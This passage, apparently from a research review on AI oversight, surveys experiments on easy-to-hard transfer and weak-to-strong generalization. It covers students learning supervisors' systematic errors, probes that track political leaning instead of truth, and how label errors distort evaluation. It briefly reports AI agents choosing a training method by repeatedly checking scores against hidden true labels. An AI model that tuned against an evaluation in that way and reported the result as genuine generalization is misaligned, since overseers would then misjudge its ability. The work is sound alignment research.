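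The evaluators helped most on hard problems when the researchers used them to choose among many solutions. In weighted voting, a generator writes many solutions, the evaluator scores each one, and the final answer whose solutions have the highest total score wins. Weighted voting beat a simple majority vote, by a larger margin on levels 4 and 5. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter models reached 52.5% accuracy on a test set of 500 problems from all five levels.

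Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator as the reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model, whose training had used answers from all levels. The breakdown by difficulty is less impressive:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
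| The same, then reinforcement learning on questions from all levels | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning on all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement from reinforcement learning was on easy problems. Accuracy on hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or three more correct answers if the test set has 262 hard problems, judging by the percentages. With a different training set, it rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, or seven more. The evaluator was therefore more useful for finding good solutions to hard problems than for teaching the generator to write them.

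In programming, an evaluator trained on introductory problems helped a 34-billion-parameter model solve harder ones. The model's single best guess fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems and 1% of competition problems. When the evaluator chose among 16 of the model's attempts, these figures rose to 10.7% and 3%.

### Transfer across ten levels of difficulty

Splitting problems into only easy and hard cannot show how quickly transfer fades as the gap in difficulty grows. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, from November 2025, divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. The researchers estimated the difficulty of every question by applying one-parameter item response theory to the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each benchmark. They then fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group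 at a time and measured the change from the zero-shot score on the other nine.

Gains were usually largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on easy questions after training on the easiest group, but its results quickly worsened from the sixth group upward. Across the benchmarks, accuracy could fall below the zero-shot score when the training and test questions differed enough in difficulty. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either, and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, it made the model worse at them. GSM8K was a partial exception, with moderate transfer in Qwen models but little in Llama models.

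These results seem to contradict those of Hase and colleagues, but the two papers measure difficulty differently. Human measures of difficulty were only weakly related to the models' own. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and several were negative. A college question may therefore be easy for a language model, and success on it would then be little evidence of transfer to problems that are hard for the model. But which labels developers can trust depends on how hard the problems are for people. The most relevant problems are hard for both people and models, and neither study isolates them.

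A student can score below zero-shot without having learned the wrong rule. The researchers updated all of each model's parameters over five passes through the training group, which contained only about 75 questions in the smallest benchmark. Such training can damage abilities the model already has. On ARC, training on any group changed the scores very little, so there was hardly any gain to carry over. As with ImageNet-Hard, the hardest groups may also contain more wrong answer keys. Stronger evidence comes from comparing training groups of the same size, where those close to the test questions in difficulty helped more than distant ones.

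### Tests that separate truth from other features

Good accuracy on hard problems can also come from a rule that only tends to agree with the truth. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction. After training on easy visual pattern puzzles, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model was about 75% accurate on much harder ones, where guessing gives 50%. But when the researchers trained the model on ordinary instructions and exam questions, it preferred disobedient responses if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying.

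Across all their tests, the trained model chose correctly 66% of the time. Its choices matched those of a simple zero-shot rule 70% of the time. That rule picks the response to which the language model assigns a higher probability. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the trained model had learned features that correlate with following instructions in the training data. Larger models transferred better between ordinary tasks but, on average, no better in tests designed to expose reliance on such features.

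In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) designed similar tests for truthfulness. One of their methods was an easy-to-hard probe, a linear classifier on a language model's activations. They trained it on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder claims. They also tested methods that use no labels, and combinations of the two approaches.

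The first test added irrelevant features. The methods had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense usually by less than two. Real political statements caused a more serious failure. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers of nearly every method, including the easy-to-hard probe, matched its political leaning better than its accuracy.

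Comparisons between numbers have no political leaning, so the easy labels didn't train the probe to ignore political leaning. This is the same problem as with the human simulator, except that the competing rule here follows a conspicuous feature of the text instead of a person's beliefs.

The second test used unbalanced data. When developers look for malicious code, nearly all the examples they can collect may be harmless. Canavan and colleagues asked each method to rank malicious sequences of computer commands below safe ones. The methods that learned from unlabeled examples never exceeded an AUC of 0.75 when at least 99% of those examples were safe. The imbalance could not affect the easy-to-hard probe, which did not use these examples. Its AUC was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Another method had reached 0.75 on that smaller model with balanced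 data. Easy labels therefore helped here, but how well they transferred depended on the model.

In the third test, some questions had no factual answer. The researchers mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political opinions. A good method should give high truth scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and intermediate scores to opinions. Let G be the scores for mathematics and P the scores for politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P. Their measure of relative confidence is

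½ Var(G) ÷ [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²].

This measure is near 1 if the political opinions all get intermediate scores, and 0.5 if their scores have the same distribution as the scores for mathematics. It was below 0.6 for every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method, even though some had an AUC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the two sets of scores have the same average, a value below 0.6 means that the variance for politics was more than two thirds of the variance for mathematics.

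A low value can also mean that a method has learned to tell mathematics from politics and gives the two different average scores. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that this explains the worst results of some methods that use no labels. Another such method was instead overconfident and marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

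Combining easy labels with unsupervised training sometimes helped, but no method did well on all three tests. The experiments did not include fine-tuning, which might behave differently from a probe. Even so, the results show that a student can be accurate on standard benchmarks while following something other than the truth. Developers may not notice this if they lack true labels for the hard task.

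### Reinforcement learning on easy tasks

In reinforcement learning, a student practices solving problems instead of only copying labels, so it might develop a method that works on harder ones. Two papers found that it can. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models trained on 802 simpler planning tasks improved on more complex ones. Every training method except plain fine-tuning helped, and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, helped most. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), models trained on Rubik's Cubes with up to three scrambling turns could also solve some with four or five.

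Other experiments found little or no benefit from training on easy tasks. *Chart-RL* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about charts. Easy training tasks slightly lowered its scores on two benchmarks, from about 35.2 to 34.8 and from 36.4 to 36.0, while hard tasks raised them to 41.1 and 40.6. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training on hard tasks usually helped more than training on easy ones, by 8.7 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter model in a simulated household. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones usually worked best.

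One reason may be that easy tasks stop providing useful feedback. In GRPO, a model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average reward. If all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. In *Chart-RL*, accuracy on the easy tasks leveled off at about 90%, while accuracy on the hard tasks began at about 20%. With eight independent attempts per question, a model with 90% accuracy would get all of them right 43% of the time, while one with 20% accuracy would get all of them wrong only 17% of the time. Poor transfer in such cases might mean that the model learned too little from the easy tasks rather than that it learned the wrong rule.

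On very hard problems, the model almost never finds a correct answer to reinforce. *POPE* (2026) trained a model on a mixture of 256 easy and 256 hard problems to test whether practice on the easy ones would help. At first, the model solved more of the hard problems at least once in 32 attempts, but it soon stopped improving, at a lower level than a model trained on the hard problems alone. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved results mainly on problems already easy for the model, and that accuracy on hard problems improved little even when training focused on them.

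These comparisons use correct rewards for hard tasks, which developers would not have if nobody could judge the answers. Their alternatives to training on easy tasks would then be no training or training on unreliable labels. By that standard, the planning and Rubik's Cube results favor training on easy tasks, while the chart results suggest that it can be useless or slightly harmful.

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, studied how a student solved problems as well as how often it was right. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a short program and an output, and asked for multiple inputs that would produce that output. The true rule is very clear, since anyone can check an answer by running the program. In training, the outputs had four to six characters and the model had to find two inputs. The harder tests asked for more inputs, used longer outputs, or used programs whose inputs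 and outputs had different lengths.

On new programs as difficult as those in training, the model was about 90% accurate. In 85% of these cases it worked backward from the output, a strategy called derivation. Accuracy was still above 80% when the task required more inputs, but it fell to 6% when the lengths differed. On the three harder tests, the model used derivation less than half the time. In the other cases, it guessed whole inputs one after another, often until it ran out of space.

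Replacing half of the training tasks with ones that had exactly one solution also helped, though these were less like the hard tests than the original tasks were, and not clearly harder. The change nearly doubled the use of derivation on the hard tests and greatly improved accuracy there, but accuracy at the training difficulty barely changed. So two students can look equally good on easy problems and differ widely on hard ones, even when both learned from the same kind of correct reward. Pang and Wang could score the hard tasks, so they could see that the new mixture worked.

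The model also has to carry out the method correctly. When three quarters of the training tasks had a single solution, the model used derivation even more often than with the equal mixture, but it was less accurate because it made more arithmetic errors and had less practice finding several solutions.

### What would be evidence beyond human ability

All of these experiments use hard problems with known answers, because the researchers need the answers to score the results. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, for which people cannot produce reliable labels however much effort they spend. On college science questions, a student that imitates a careful expert would score as well as one that reports the truth, so researchers can't tell from high accuracy which rule the student learned.

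The problems are also hard for people only in the sense that they take longer or are more tedious. A patient person can still check a math problem with eleven steps instead of two, or one of Pang and Wang's puzzles with a longer output. Success on such problems shows that a student can extend a method to longer cases, but not what the student would do when an expert's reasoning leads to the wrong answer.

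The students may also have seen the hard questions and their answers during pretraining, in which case a few easy examples might only have prompted them to recall memorized answers. Hase and colleagues say they could not rule this out, and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* reports the same limitation. Newly generated puzzles largely avoid the problem, and results on them are mixed.

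Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure transfer to a task they cannot evaluate, so developers would have to understand generalization well enough to predict it. Clymer and colleagues compare their tests to wind tunnels, which let engineers study aircraft parts before a flight. They found that small models' results predicted those of larger ones fairly well. Across their 69 tests, the accuracies of the 13-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.95. However, the models they tested were within a factor of about ten in size, and people could judge all the tasks.

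A more demanding test would use questions that a particular group of people usually gets wrong, with answers that better-informed experts have established. The questions should be new, so that they cannot be in the pretraining data, and have several possible answers. One student would train only on related questions that the group gets right, and a copy would train on true labels for hard questions. On new hard questions, the possible results would mean different things:

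| Student trained on easy questions | Copy trained on hard questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Mostly right | The true rule carried over |
| Usually gives the group's wrong answer | Mostly right | The student could learn the truth but followed the group's rule |
| Wrong in many different ways | Mostly right | Easy training did not provide or bring out the necessary skill |
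| Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | The questions may be too hard for the student, so the test is inconclusive |

The second row is distinct from the third because each question has several possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, any wrong answer would match the group's.

The first result would support relying on easy labels, especially if it held for several groups with different misconceptions and if irrelevant cues, such as a professor's opinion, did not change the students' answers. But the students might still be imitating the better-informed experts, so researchers would also need to vary how much harder the hard questions are than the easy ones. If the easy-trained student still performed as well as the copy as this gap grew, developers would have some reason to expect the same on problems just beyond what experts can judge. A steady decline, like the fall in recovery from 74% to 57%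 in the school science experiment, would count against relying on easy labels for much harder problems.

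## Do students learn the truth or the supervisor's errors?

Transfer from easy problems is uncertain, so developers may prefer to train on hard problems, with whatever labels a supervisor can provide. Those labels follow the wrong rule wherever the supervisor is usually mistaken. This concept shift harms a student only if the student reproduces the mistakes. It may not reproduce them if they have no pattern it can learn, or if it already tends to give a better answer.

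### Students with weaker supervisors

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They tested them on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on the first moves of chess puzzles, and on reward modeling, which means predicting which ChatGPT responses people preferred. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but PGR varied a great deal between tasks:

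| Task | Typical PGR | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

Reward modeling is the task most like ordinary training on human feedback, so its low PGR matters most for supervision.

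The students were learning some of their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every training example once. Since no example had been repeated, the student must have been learning a general pattern in the mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on language questions, but finding the peak requires true labels.

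Another sign of copying is how often the student agrees with the supervisor. A student that always told the truth would agree exactly as often as the supervisor was right, and Burns and colleagues often found noticeably more agreement than that. For yes-or-no questions, let w be the supervisor's accuracy and q the share of the supervisor's errors that the student copies. Then

agreement − student's accuracy = (1 − w)(2q − 1),

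because agreeing and being right are the same thing where the supervisor is right, and opposites where it is wrong. Agreement is therefore higher than the student's accuracy only if the student copies more than half of the errors. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to imitate.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying with an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. The target for each question is

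(1 − α) × (supervisor's probability of yes) + α × (student's current answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no).

For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. After that, if the student predicts no and the supervisor gives yes a probability of 100%, the target is a 25% chance of yes, which still favors no. The supervisor therefore influences the student mostly early in training. To stop the student from giving the same answer to everything, the researchers set its cutoff so that half of each batch counted as yes, which assumes that the two answers are about equally common.

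With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students. In the few settings where it worked best, students agreed with the supervisor less often than they were correct, so they copied fewer than half of its errors. A chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next, was more useful in chess, but it barely helped on language questions and did not help on reward modeling.

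Later methods have reached higher PGRs on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend a week tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences, and the best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then found a method that reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the same method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so true labels guided their choice of method, even though the students never trained on those labels.

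### Equal error rates, different errors

Burns and colleagues also tested directly whether the pattern of errors matters. They trained linear classifiers, as both supervisors and student, on a mid-sized model's internal features for a set of science questions. Each supervisor could use only the first k features, while the student could use all of them, so the student could imitate any supervisor perfectly by ignoring the extra features. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with true labels and then labeled another 13,000 for the student.

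Students trained on their supervisors' labels were hardly more accurate than the supervisors, and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. The researchers then replaced the labels with true ones and flipped some at random to match each supervisor's error rate. Students trained on the new labels were much more accurate than those labels.

A third experiment combined both kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from the supervisor with 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, because it averaged away the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

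The same appendix tests more realistic patterns on several of the language tasks. Every set of labels had the same error rate as a real weak model, but the errors were in different places:

- where the weak model itself made them
- on random questions
- on the longest questions, or on the shortest
- on the questions where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- on the questions where that strong model was most confidently correct.

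PGR differed widely between these sets, and so did the way students learned. With random errors, accuracy often improved throughout training. With a weak model's errors, students often improved and then began to copy the mistakes. When the errors were on the longest questions, copying began much sooner, presumably because length is so easy to detect.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every question and asked what the student thought, so imitating the supervisor took no skill. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

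This result makes the main experiments less reassuring. The students in those experiments had no special experience of predicting what a small language model would get wrong. But pretraining gives models practice in predicting people's mistakes, so human errors may be more like the errors in the last test than like random noise. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the main ways their setup may be too optimistic.

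### What a student cannot represent

A short calculation explains these results when the labels are numbers and training minimizes squared error. Let f be the true answer as a function of the problem, and let the supervisor's answer be f + e, where e is its error. Suppose the student can represent any weighted sum of its features. For any function h, let Ph be the closest function to h that the student can represent, and let Qh be the remainder, h − Ph. Let |h|² be the average of h² over all problems.

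With unlimited labels, the student learns P(f + e) = Pf + Pe. Its error is therefore

Pf + Pe − f = Pe − Qf.

The two parts are uncorrelated, because a remainder is always uncorrelated with anything the student can represent. So

student's squared error = |Pe|² + |Qf|², and

supervisor's squared error = |Pe|² + |Qe|².

The student learns Pe, the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent, but not Qe, the part that it cannot. It also adds an error of |Qf|², where Qf is the part of the truth that it cannot represent. The student is more accurate than its supervisor if |Qe|² is larger than |Qf|².

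Suppose raters score handwritten essays, and the student sees only a typed copy of the text. Raters give too much credit for neat handwriting and for length. Essays also contain diagrams, which the raters judge correctly but the student cannot see. Handwriting, diagrams and the text are unrelated to one another. Here are two groups of raters with the same total error:

| | Raters mostly biased by handwriting | Raters mostly biased by length |
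|---|---|---|
| Error from handwriting (student cannot represent) | 4 | 1 |
| Error from length (student can represent) | 1 | 4 |
| Raters' squared error | 5 | 5 |
| Student's error from missing the diagrams | 2 | 2 |
| Student's squared error | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The student is better than the first group of raters and worse than the second. The essays are invented, but the errors of 5, 3 and 6 come from a two-direction example in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026). If people with neat handwriting also wrote longer essays, the student would also learn part of the handwriting bias, because length would help predict that bias.

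Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had already proved a more general result for students that can represent the truth. The student's functions need only form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Then

student's squared error ≤ supervisor's squared error − misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's after training. Developers can measure misfit without true labels, and in experiments it predicted the student's gain almost exactly. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to other losses, including the cross-entropy loss common in classification.

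Misfit can overstate the student's improvement over its supervisor if the student cannot represent the truth. In the essay example, the misfit includes the diagrams as well as the handwriting, so it is 4 + 2 = 6 for the first group of raters and 1 + 2 = 3 for the second. But the student improves on the first group by only 2 and does worse than the second by 1. The convexity condition holds when developers train only a model's last linear layer, but generally not when they fine-tune the whole network.

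### Errors of omission

Supervisors often make errors by leaving something out. For example, a reviewer who cannot follow the logic of a proof may judge it only by its notation and layout. Being more capable than the supervisor makes this problem worse, because a student that can follow the logic can represent exactly what the labels leave out. With enough labels, it will learn that logic does not affect the label.

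*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) measures the overlap between what a supervisor's main internal features fail to cover and what the student's main features do cover. The larger this overlap, the further the student's predictions are from those it would have made after training on true labels. Computing the overlap requires only unlabeled problems, and it predicted trends in student performance in experiments with 52 language models.

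Their theory also distinguishes fitting a wrong label from learning the error behind it. A large network can reproduce every wrong label in its training set and still answer new problems correctly if the errors are not aligned with its main features. So developers cannot conclude from low training loss alone that the student has adopted the supervisor's rule.

But Burns and colleagues' largest students copied the fewest errors, when they should have copied the most if students inherit everything they can represent. Short training may be one reason. Theories of how a student beats its supervisor have assumed that the student has greater capacity, stronger regularization, or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether any of these is necessary. In its simplest case, both models are linear regressions of the same kind, and the student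 trains to convergence on new inputs labeled by the supervisor. With at least as many labels as parameters, such a student would normally reproduce the supervisor exactly, so any advantage has to come from having fewer labels than parameters.

In favorable conditions, a student can have a much smaller error than its supervisor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studied networks with a fixed random first layer, in which the student was wider than its supervisor. For one simple kind of target, the student's error was proportional to the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error tenfold would reduce the student's a hundredfold. For other targets and stopping times, the improvement was smaller or disappeared.

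### Features learned in pretraining

Pretraining provides another explanation, because it gives the student a starting point from which even flawed labels can push it toward the truth. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, modeled this for a student that has to find one important direction in its inputs. Let r be the distance between the student's direction and the true one. Close enough to the truth, training on the supervisor's labels still moves the student closer on average as long as

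μr² > φr, or r > φ ÷ μ.

Here μ measures how strongly true labels would pull the student toward the truth, and φ is a limit on how much the supervisor's errors can distort that pull. The student improves until r is about φ ÷ μ, after which the supervisor's bias can prevent further improvement. Students in Burns and colleagues' experiments similarly improved at first and then stalled.

In this theory, the student has to start in a region around the true direction. From a random starting point, it learns almost nothing, even from true labels. Yao and colleagues could prove that the region extends between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees from the true direction, depending on the type of network, but in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees. They also tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their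 supervisors, but as pretraining continued, students began to beat them fairly abruptly. This tended to happen when simple linear representations of concepts appeared inside the model, though the correlation does not show that one caused the other.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assumed that pretraining had narrowed the search to s dimensions without revealing which direction within them mattered. The student can then find that direction with about s^(3/2) examples labeled by the supervisor, up to constants and logarithmic factors. With s = 100, that is about 1,000 examples, however many dimensions the inputs have. The supervisor must already be fairly accurate, and the theorem does not guarantee that the student finds the direction more precisely than the supervisor did. Awano and Suzuki do prove that the student learns the task with less damage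 to its other abilities than ordinary fine-tuning would cause.

In both theories, the supervisor's error limits how strong the guarantee can be. The theories explain why a student needs only rough guidance, but not how it could recover from misleading guidance.

Burns and colleagues found some evidence that preparing the student's features helps. They first trained students to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, ignoring which responses people preferred, and then trained them on the supervisor's preferences. The added first step raised PGR on reward modeling by 10 to 20 percentage points. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it brought PGR to about 30–40%.

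They also found that a student's internal features can reflect the truth better than its answers do. On a selection of language tasks, a linear classifier trained with true labels on the original model's features was 72% accurate. After they fine-tuned the model on the supervisor's labels, a new classifier trained the same way was 78% accurate. Fine-tuning the model on true labels instead gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's features, even though its own answers still repeated some of the supervisor's errors.

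### Supervisors on unfamiliar problems

In these experiments, the supervisor labeled problems of the same kind as those it had learned from. People judging work beyond their ability may face problems unlike those they learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tested this by training a supervisor on ordinary photographs from ImageNet and having it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For each kind, a student learned from the supervisor's labels and was then tested on images with the same corruption. On 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor.

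The result shows that a stronger student can still learn a weaker supervisor's errors. This may be because corruption makes those errors more regular. For example, if a supervisor mistakes most blurred animals for the same species, a capable student can easily learn to do the same. Corruption would then have turned errors that the student cannot represent into errors that it can. One could test this by comparing the supervisor's actual labels with labels that have the same number of errors in random places, as Burns and colleagues did on ordinary data.

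The researchers proposed using several supervisors. They found that supervisors that differed only in their random starting values varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so choosing well among them matters. Their method first trains the student on examples where all the supervisors agree. It then alternates between adjusting the student and adjusting the weight given to each supervisor, to make the student's answers fit the weighted labels. In most cases, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the largest weight, although the student never saw true labels. On unfamiliar data, the method outperformed the best alternative by more than 30% on image classification, text classification and preference training. But if the supervisors share a misconception, the student will begin by learning it, because it trains first on the examples where they agree.

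### Choosing among supervisors

A less accurate supervisor can be a better teacher. In the essay example, raters with a squared error of 6, all from handwriting, would produce a better student than raters with a squared error of 5, mostly from length. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did.

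Li and Cai proved that unlabeled data cannot always show which supervisor to use. In their example, each problem has three independent features, u, v and z, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 answers 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 answers −2u + z − v. The true answer is u/2 + v in world A and −u/2 − v in world B. The problems and the supervisors' answers are identical in both worlds, but the squared errors are different:

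| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on supervisor 1's answers | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Student trained with the best weights | 2 | 2 |

In world A, training a student on supervisor 1 makes the answers worse, and in world B it makes them better. Using one world's best weights in the other raises the squared error from 2 to 3. Equal weights give 2.25 in both worlds, and no way of choosing weights without true labels can guarantee a lower expected error. Comparing the supervisors doesn't help, because it shows only how their errors differ, not which errors they share.

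The developers can make this choice with a few true labels. They only need to know whether the true coefficient of u is ½ or −½, and they can estimate it by averaging the true answer times u. With n noise-free labels, choosing the weights from this estimate adds 1/n to the squared error on average. Four labels therefore do as well as equal weights, and 100 labels reduce the added error to 0.01. In general, the bound on the added error grows with the number of supervisors minus one and is inversely proportional to n. It does not depend on the student's number of features.

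This is encouraging because true labels only have to correct the choice of weights, not teach the whole task. However, the theorems only cover squared error and students whose answers depend linearly on the labels, and all the experiments used artificial data. A random sample of true labels may also miss the problems that matter. If one type of hard problem makes up 0.1% of all problems, 100 random labels will include none of that type about 90% of the time. Collecting more labels also does not produce true ones for problems that nobody can solve.

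### Prior knowledge and the worst case

Students can beat their supervisors without contradicting the irreducible error that Zhu and colleagues proved. That error is for a worst case that assumes nothing about what the student already knows, and it includes a world in which the running example's hard questions have the opposite answers.

If a student overrules the supervisor's usual answer on 80% of the hard questions, it is wrong on 20% of them in the running example and 80% in the opposite world. Pretraining cannot lower both error rates at once. It helps because the student is more likely to overrule the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues tested their students on questions whose answers people knew and had probably discussed in the pretraining data, which would have helped the students favor the right world. Their results do not show how often a student would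 favor the right world on questions that no one has answered.

One of the methods that Wen and colleagues' agents discovered makes this use of prior knowledge explicit. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each question, then combines the supervisor's label with the untrained student's own opinion according to Bayes' rule. Suppose the student initially gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of yes, and the supervisor says no. If the supervisor is right 85% of the time on such questions, the odds become

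9 × 0.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.6 to 1,

still in favor of yes. If the supervisor is right only half the time, the odds stay at 9 to 1. If the student began at even odds instead, a label from the 85% reliable supervisor would settle the matter in favor of no.

This method had a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences. When the researchers tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 on production data, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They found that the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, though they suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would have helped. The method also estimates the supervisor's reliability partly from whether the supervisor agrees with the student, so if the student is confidently wrong, the method will treat correct labels as unreliable.

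Other approaches that avoid the worst case also use extra information. Somerstep and colleagues' latent concept model assumes that the strong model can already answer well, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust functions learn from problems with known answers.

### Error patterns that would settle the question

Whether supervision of very hard problems behaves like noise or like a false rule depends on how predictable the supervisor's errors are to the student. For yes-or-no questions, the theory and experiments suggest the following outcomes:

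| Supervisor's errors on hard questions | Student trained on few labels | Student trained on many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional slips that vary from one label to the next | Mostly the truth | The truth |
| Fixed errors in places the student cannot predict | Mostly the truth | Mostly the truth on new questions |
| A regular pattern that is less familiar to the student than the truth | Often the truth | Increasingly the supervisor's errors |
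| A regular pattern that the student already knows well, such as a common misconception | Often the supervisor's errors | The supervisor's errors |

The second row applies only if the supervisor is right on most of the questions that look alike to the student. If the supervisor gets 60% of some recognizable type of question wrong, the student will learn to give the wrong answer to that type, even if it can't tell which of the supervisor's answers are wrong.

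To find out which row describes human supervisors, researchers could have people label hard questions whose answers the researchers know but the labelers don't. They would train one student on these labels and a copy of it on labels with the same number of errors at each difficulty level, but in random places. If both did equally well on new hard questions, the people's errors would be acting as noise. If the first student were no more accurate than the people while the copy was much better, the first would have learned the people's mistakes. The comparison is informative only at difficulty levels where people are right more than half the time, because on harder questions even random errors would teach the copy the wrong answers.

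Repeating the test with increasing numbers of labels would show whether a student that starts well later begins to copy the supervisor's errors. Most of the evidence so far comes from small models as supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders label data for strong models, which would at least replace a small model's errors with human ones. Labels from adult experts would be a harder test, because the text that models learn from is more likely to contain experts' mistakes, along with confident arguments for them.

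## Can performance beyond the supervisor be measured?

Comparing students in this way requires true answers to the hard questions. If developers have only the supervisor's labels, they can still count how often a student matches them, but the wrong student may win. Suppose that in the running example one student always reports the truth and another always gives the supervisor's usual answer:

| Questions | Scored against | Student that reports the truth | Student that gives the supervisor's usual answer |
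|---|---|---|---|
| All | Truth | 100% | 90% |
| All | Fresh supervisor labels | 85% | 87% |
| Hard | Truth | 100% | 0% |
| Hard | Fresh supervisor labels | 40% | 60% |

If the true rule carries over from easy questions to hard ones, training on the easy ones should produce the first student. Training on many supervisor labels should produce the second, unless the student's prior knowledge prevents it. Scoring students against the supervisor's labels favors the second student, most clearly on the hard questions, where a student that was always right would score 40% and one that guessed by coin toss would score 50%.

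### How label errors distort a score

Let θ be the student's true accuracy, w the accuracy of the test labels, and m the measured accuracy, which is how often the two match. On a yes-or-no question, they match if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the earlier formula for randomly flipped labels becomes

m = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)θ.

With labels that are 85% accurate, the measured gap between a perfect student and one that is 90% accurate shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the perfect student still ranks first. If the label accuracy w is below one half, as it is on the hard questions, the factor 2w − 1 that scales the gap is negative and the ranking reverses.

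Students and supervisors often fail on the same questions. Let b be the share of questions that both get wrong. They are then both right on θ + w − 1 + b of the questions, so

m = θ + w − 1 + 2b.

If a student is 90% accurate, b can be anything from 0 to 0.10, and the measured accuracy m can be anything from 75% to 95%. The student that gives the supervisor's usual answer is wrong on all the hard questions, and a fresh label is wrong on 60% of them, so b is 0.06 and m is 87%.

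For two students scored against the same labels,

m₁ − m₂ = (θ₁ − θ₂) + 2(b₁ − b₂).

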